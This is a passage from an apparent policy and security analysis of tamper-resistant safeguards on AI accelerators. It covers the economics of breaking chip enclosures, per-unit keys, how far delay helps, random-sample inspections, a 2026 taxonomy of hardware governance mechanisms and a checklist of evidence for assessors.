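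Purpose-built designs might do better, but there is little evidence that they would. Ansari doubts that the 40,000 transistors allotted to each of Petrie's security blocks are enough for the defences that smartcards have needed. O'Gara and colleagues, whose report grew out of a workshop that included hardware-security researchers, still listed protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open challenge.

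### One break for all

The third premise combines two kinds of discovery, because an attacker who opens one unit may learn a secret, a method, or both. If all units share the secret, learning it breaks them all. If each unit has its own secret, the method may still work on other units, but the attacker has to repeat it on each one.

Anderson's textbook contrasts the smartcards used for pay television with those used by banks. Pay-television cards often contained the same secret key, so a pirate who extracted it from one card could sell hundreds of thousands of copies. Someone who breaks into a bank card can take money from only one account. The bank card doesn't need to be harder to open, because there is much less to gain from opening it.

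Similarly, nuclear weapons designers in the 1960s worried that a maintenance engineer might learn a weapon's arming code while replacing its power supply, so they let only a small batch of warheads share each code. For accelerators, a unique key for each chip would be better still, and the chip can generate it during manufacture.

Once every unit has its own key, the cost of repeating the attack becomes crucial. If *D* is the cost of developing it, *c* the cost of each success and *v* the value of an unlocked unit, the attack pays only when the number of units exceeds:

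*D* ÷ (*v* − *c*)

If *c* is greater than *v*, it never pays. Suppose development costs $10 million and an unlocked accelerator is worth $30,000 to the operator.

| Attack | Cost of each success | Units needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaw that anyone can exploit in seconds | Almost nothing | About 330 |
| Laboratory work costing $20,000 a unit, always successful | $20,000 | 1,000 |
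| The same work, but half the attempts ruin the unit | $70,000 | It never pays |

In the last row, each success takes two attempts, at $40,000, and destroys one accelerator worth $30,000. Raising the failure rate can therefore protect a hall better than making the attack harder to invent. The table also shows why the third premise is most dangerous for software flaws. The controller can respond to a software flaw with a firmware update and renew licences only for chips that have installed it, as long as the flaw doesn't also let a chip misreport its firmware.

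Ansari applies this reasoning to three groups of attackers. Commercial companies mostly look for software flaws. Well-funded non-state groups can attack some chips physically, but not on an industrial scale. States can open and modify individual chips, though Ansari considers it economically implausible that even they could do this to thousands. A safeguard should therefore make cheating more expensive than compliance for the first two groups, and leave evidence of tampering by the third.

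States could also insert a hidden weakness into the chip during design, manufacturing or packaging. Ansari considers this the more serious threat from states. Unique keys don't protect against it, because every unit would leave the factory already compromised.

The cost of defeating each enclosure does little to protect the model's developer, because a thief needs to succeed only once. The holder's possession of the hardware is therefore a much stronger argument against relying on an enclosure to protect one very valuable secret than against using enclosures to control thousands of chips.

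### When delay is enough

If the holder will eventually defeat the safeguard, the controller needs to know how long it has to last. Suppose an accelerator is useful to a prohibited project for four years, and the holder needs 18 months to develop an attack. The safeguard then denies the project more than a third of the accelerator's useful life, and probably more than a third of its value, since a chip is most competitive when it is new.

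Delay is worth less for secrets that stay dangerous. If the stored model could help someone design a weapon, stealing it in 2030 might do as much harm as stealing it now.

The controller also has to use the time it takes an attacker to break the safeguard. Pay-television companies loaded several keys or algorithms onto each card, and when pirate cards appeared, the companies switched legitimate customers to a key or algorithm that had not yet been used. The pirates' customers lost their channels until someone repeated the attack. When this no longer worked, the companies could replace the cards, which were much cheaper than the boxes they went into. Anderson attributes much of the later improvement to legal action against pirates and better coordination of legal and technical measures.

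Accelerators are too expensive to replace after each successful attack, but a guard on a separate card would be easier to replace. At an assumed $500 each, 10,000 new guards would cost $5 million, compared with $300 million for new accelerators. Separate hardware has this advantage regardless of how well the first version resists attack. However, technicians could also remove a replaceable guard, so the accelerator would have to be designed not to run without it.

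### Finding altered units by sampling

A controller who can't prevent tampering may still be able to detect it. Anderson and Kuhn knew of only two tamper-resistant packages designed to withstand a well-funded organisation with unsupervised access. Both were sensors for checking compliance with arms treaties. The one that countries used measured underground nuclear tests. Engineers put its seismometers in a steel tube, lowered the tube into a drill hole and filled the hole with concrete, so the seismometers would probably detect any attempt to reach them. Random inspections provided a further check.

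The controller near Kuala Lumpur could combine sealed enclosures with inspections in the same way. Suppose the operator has altered 100 of the 10,000 units, or 1%. The calculation is the same as for missing accelerators, so an inspector who checks 300 at random finds at least one altered unit with a probability of:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

At five minutes a unit, the inspection would take 25 hours. If the inspector returned every three months and picked a new sample each time, an operator who left the altered units in place would have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of escaping detection for a year.

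Sampling is much weaker when the operator has altered only a few units.

| Altered units in the hall | Chance that 300 inspections find one | Inspections needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | About 300 |
| 10 | 26% | About 2,600 |
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 |

An operator who wants computing power has to alter many units and so will probably get caught, but one who wants the model's key needs to alter only a single unit. Inspection would also come too late to protect the key, because finding a broken seal doesn't make the key secret again. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff to be effective. These seem especially useful when few machines have been altered, because a technician may know exactly where they are.

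The calculation also assumes that the inspector recognises every altered unit. If the operator copied the seals so well that the inspector noticed only one altered unit in ten, the chance of finding any among the 300 would fall from 95% to 26%. With perfect copies it would be zero, however many units the inspector examined. Ansari suggests also checking for tampering by cutting up chips and looking for inconsistencies in the register. At $30,000 an accelerator, destroying 300 would cost $9 million, so a controller would probably cut up only a few suspicious ones.

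Finally, inspectors need access to every room, because an operator who could keep them out of one could put all 100 altered units there. Even an honest government may refuse access, as happened during negotiations on a nuclear test ban in early 1963. War on the Rocks recounts that the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year while the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspections would also have given each side a chance to spy on the other. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

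An inspector in a data centre could likewise learn which machines do military work, or how a company trains its models. To check seals, at least, the inspector does not need to see what the accelerators are computing. The operator could bring each selected unit to a separate room, if the inspector could confirm that it was the right one.

### What the 2026 taxonomy found

Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or enforcing limits on AI hardware. Some get more than one rating, because an easy version may be ready long before a secure one.

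| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Cloud billing records, rough power monitoring, physical inspection |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Timed location checks, chip registers, checks on customers' identity |
| Requires research and development | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Counting operations on the chip, sealed guarantee processors, hardware off-switches |
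| Speculative | Only a concept | Training runs that start only after several governments sign |

The mechanisms that an international treaty would most need are mostly the least mature. They include counting operations on the chip, hardware off-switches and proof of training. In proof of training, a developer saves snapshots of a model during training, and a verifier repeats selected parts of the training to check the snapshots. A national regulator is in a better position because it can rely on cloud companies' records and its own legal powers.

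Physical inspection is an exception. Ansari rates it as ready to use and well suited to a treaty, though it takes a lot of work and can't be continuous. Scher and Thiergart similarly concluded in 2024 that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of development, but that access to data centres could often make up for missing technology. This makes any dispute over access more serious, because governments would be relying on inspections while the technical alternatives were not ready.

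There may be little time to develop those alternatives. Ansari expects the most important to take six to eight years or more in total. Governments can require them only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and Ansari thinks this power could weaken by about 2032, or by about 2036 on a more optimistic view. Work that began in 2026 might therefore finish too late or with only a couple of years to spare.

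The ratings are Ansari's judgement, based on published work, and secret projects may be further ahead. The ratings also measure readiness more than strength. For example, Ansari rates the classifiers that recognise AI training as deployable only where customers cooperate. Licensing by cryptographic signature is near-term if it builds on existing commercial security, but still needs research if it has to resist a state that has the chips. This largely explains why Petrie could expect a firmware licence within a year while Ansari says hardware enforcement needs much more work.

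Ansari advises governments to fund the immature mechanisms instead of passing laws that assume they already exist. A law could still require weak versions now, if legislators were clear about which attackers those versions would stop.

### What an assessor should ask for

An assessor should start with a written threat statement, because "secure" means little without a named attacker. For the hall near Kuala Lumpur, the statement might specify an operator with 50 spare accelerators, two years and $10 million. It should also say how many compromised units the controller can tolerate. Anderson and Kuhn recommend designing systems so that an attacker who breaks into a moderate number of devices doesn't cause a disaster.

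Someone independent should then try to break the safeguard. Competing laboratories subject nuclear weapons to hostile testing, while banks in the 1990s resisted any such review. As the payment-terminal study showed, a certificate is a poor substitute for this testing. Keeping the design secret also helps little. Anderson writes that almost none of the real attacks on smartcards used inside information, and that most began with a card bought in the ordinary way. The testers should therefore have the full design and several units they are allowed to destroy.

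Drills need to include the final action. Anderson and Kuhn heard that when engineers tested the self-destruct charge in a control device for airborne command posts, chip fragments 1 mm across survived. The software's developers then split each key into two parts and stored them more than 1 mm apart. A test that stopped at the sensor would have missed the problem. As with the fuses, one success is weak evidence, but 30 correct erasures in a row would make the assessor about 95% confident that fewer than one accelerator in ten would fail.

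The units tested should come from current production. According to Anderson's textbook, memory that clears properly in one test may not do so when the test is repeated on the same make of chip bought a year later, because the manufacturer has no particular reason to keep that property constant.

Maintenance access can defeat a well-designed safeguard. Service engineers could defeat the early bank modules in two visits because changing the battery gave them access to the sensors. Manufacturers solved this by moving the battery outside the sealed part, as Anderson explained in 2001. Sending a guard with the engineer helped less, because few guards could tell a repair from an attack.

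Rules about command keys can fail just as easily. Some banks split a master key between two managers so that neither could use it alone, but managers often gave both parts to the engineer to save themselves the trouble. One dishonest engineer had them type the parts into a laptop that recorded them. An assessor should watch the managers use the keys as well as read the procedure, especially since a stolen command key could create the single point of failure that Nvidia warns about.

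Estimates of random failure rates belong in the file too, but they don't show how the safeguard would perform against someone trying to defeat it. The table lists the main claims to check.

| Claim | Evidence to ask for | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| It resists the expected attacker | A threat statement with the attacker's budget, time, access and spare units | The seller calls it "tamper-proof" or excludes physical attacks |
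| Independent experts have tried to break it | A report by testers the controller chose, covering the software as well as the enclosure | There is only a certificate, or the testers had no units to destroy |
| One break stays small | A list of all secrets that units share, and the cost of attacking each further unit | One stolen key opens every unit |
| The full response works | Timed, unannounced drills that really lock or erase units from current production | Tests stop at the sensor |
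| Maintenance doesn't weaken it | Battery and update records, and a list of the parts technicians can reach | Technicians can open the protected part, or updates wait for months |
| Nobody can misuse the commands | The names of the key holders, the number of signatures needed and a log of every use | One person can get hold of all the keys |
| The controller would notice tampering | A complete register, and the right to inspect units picked at random | The operator chooses the units or the date |
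| The operator can recover from a false trip | A rehearsed plan with backup copies, a deadline and a named person who can release the machines | Nobody has ever restored a unit after a trip |
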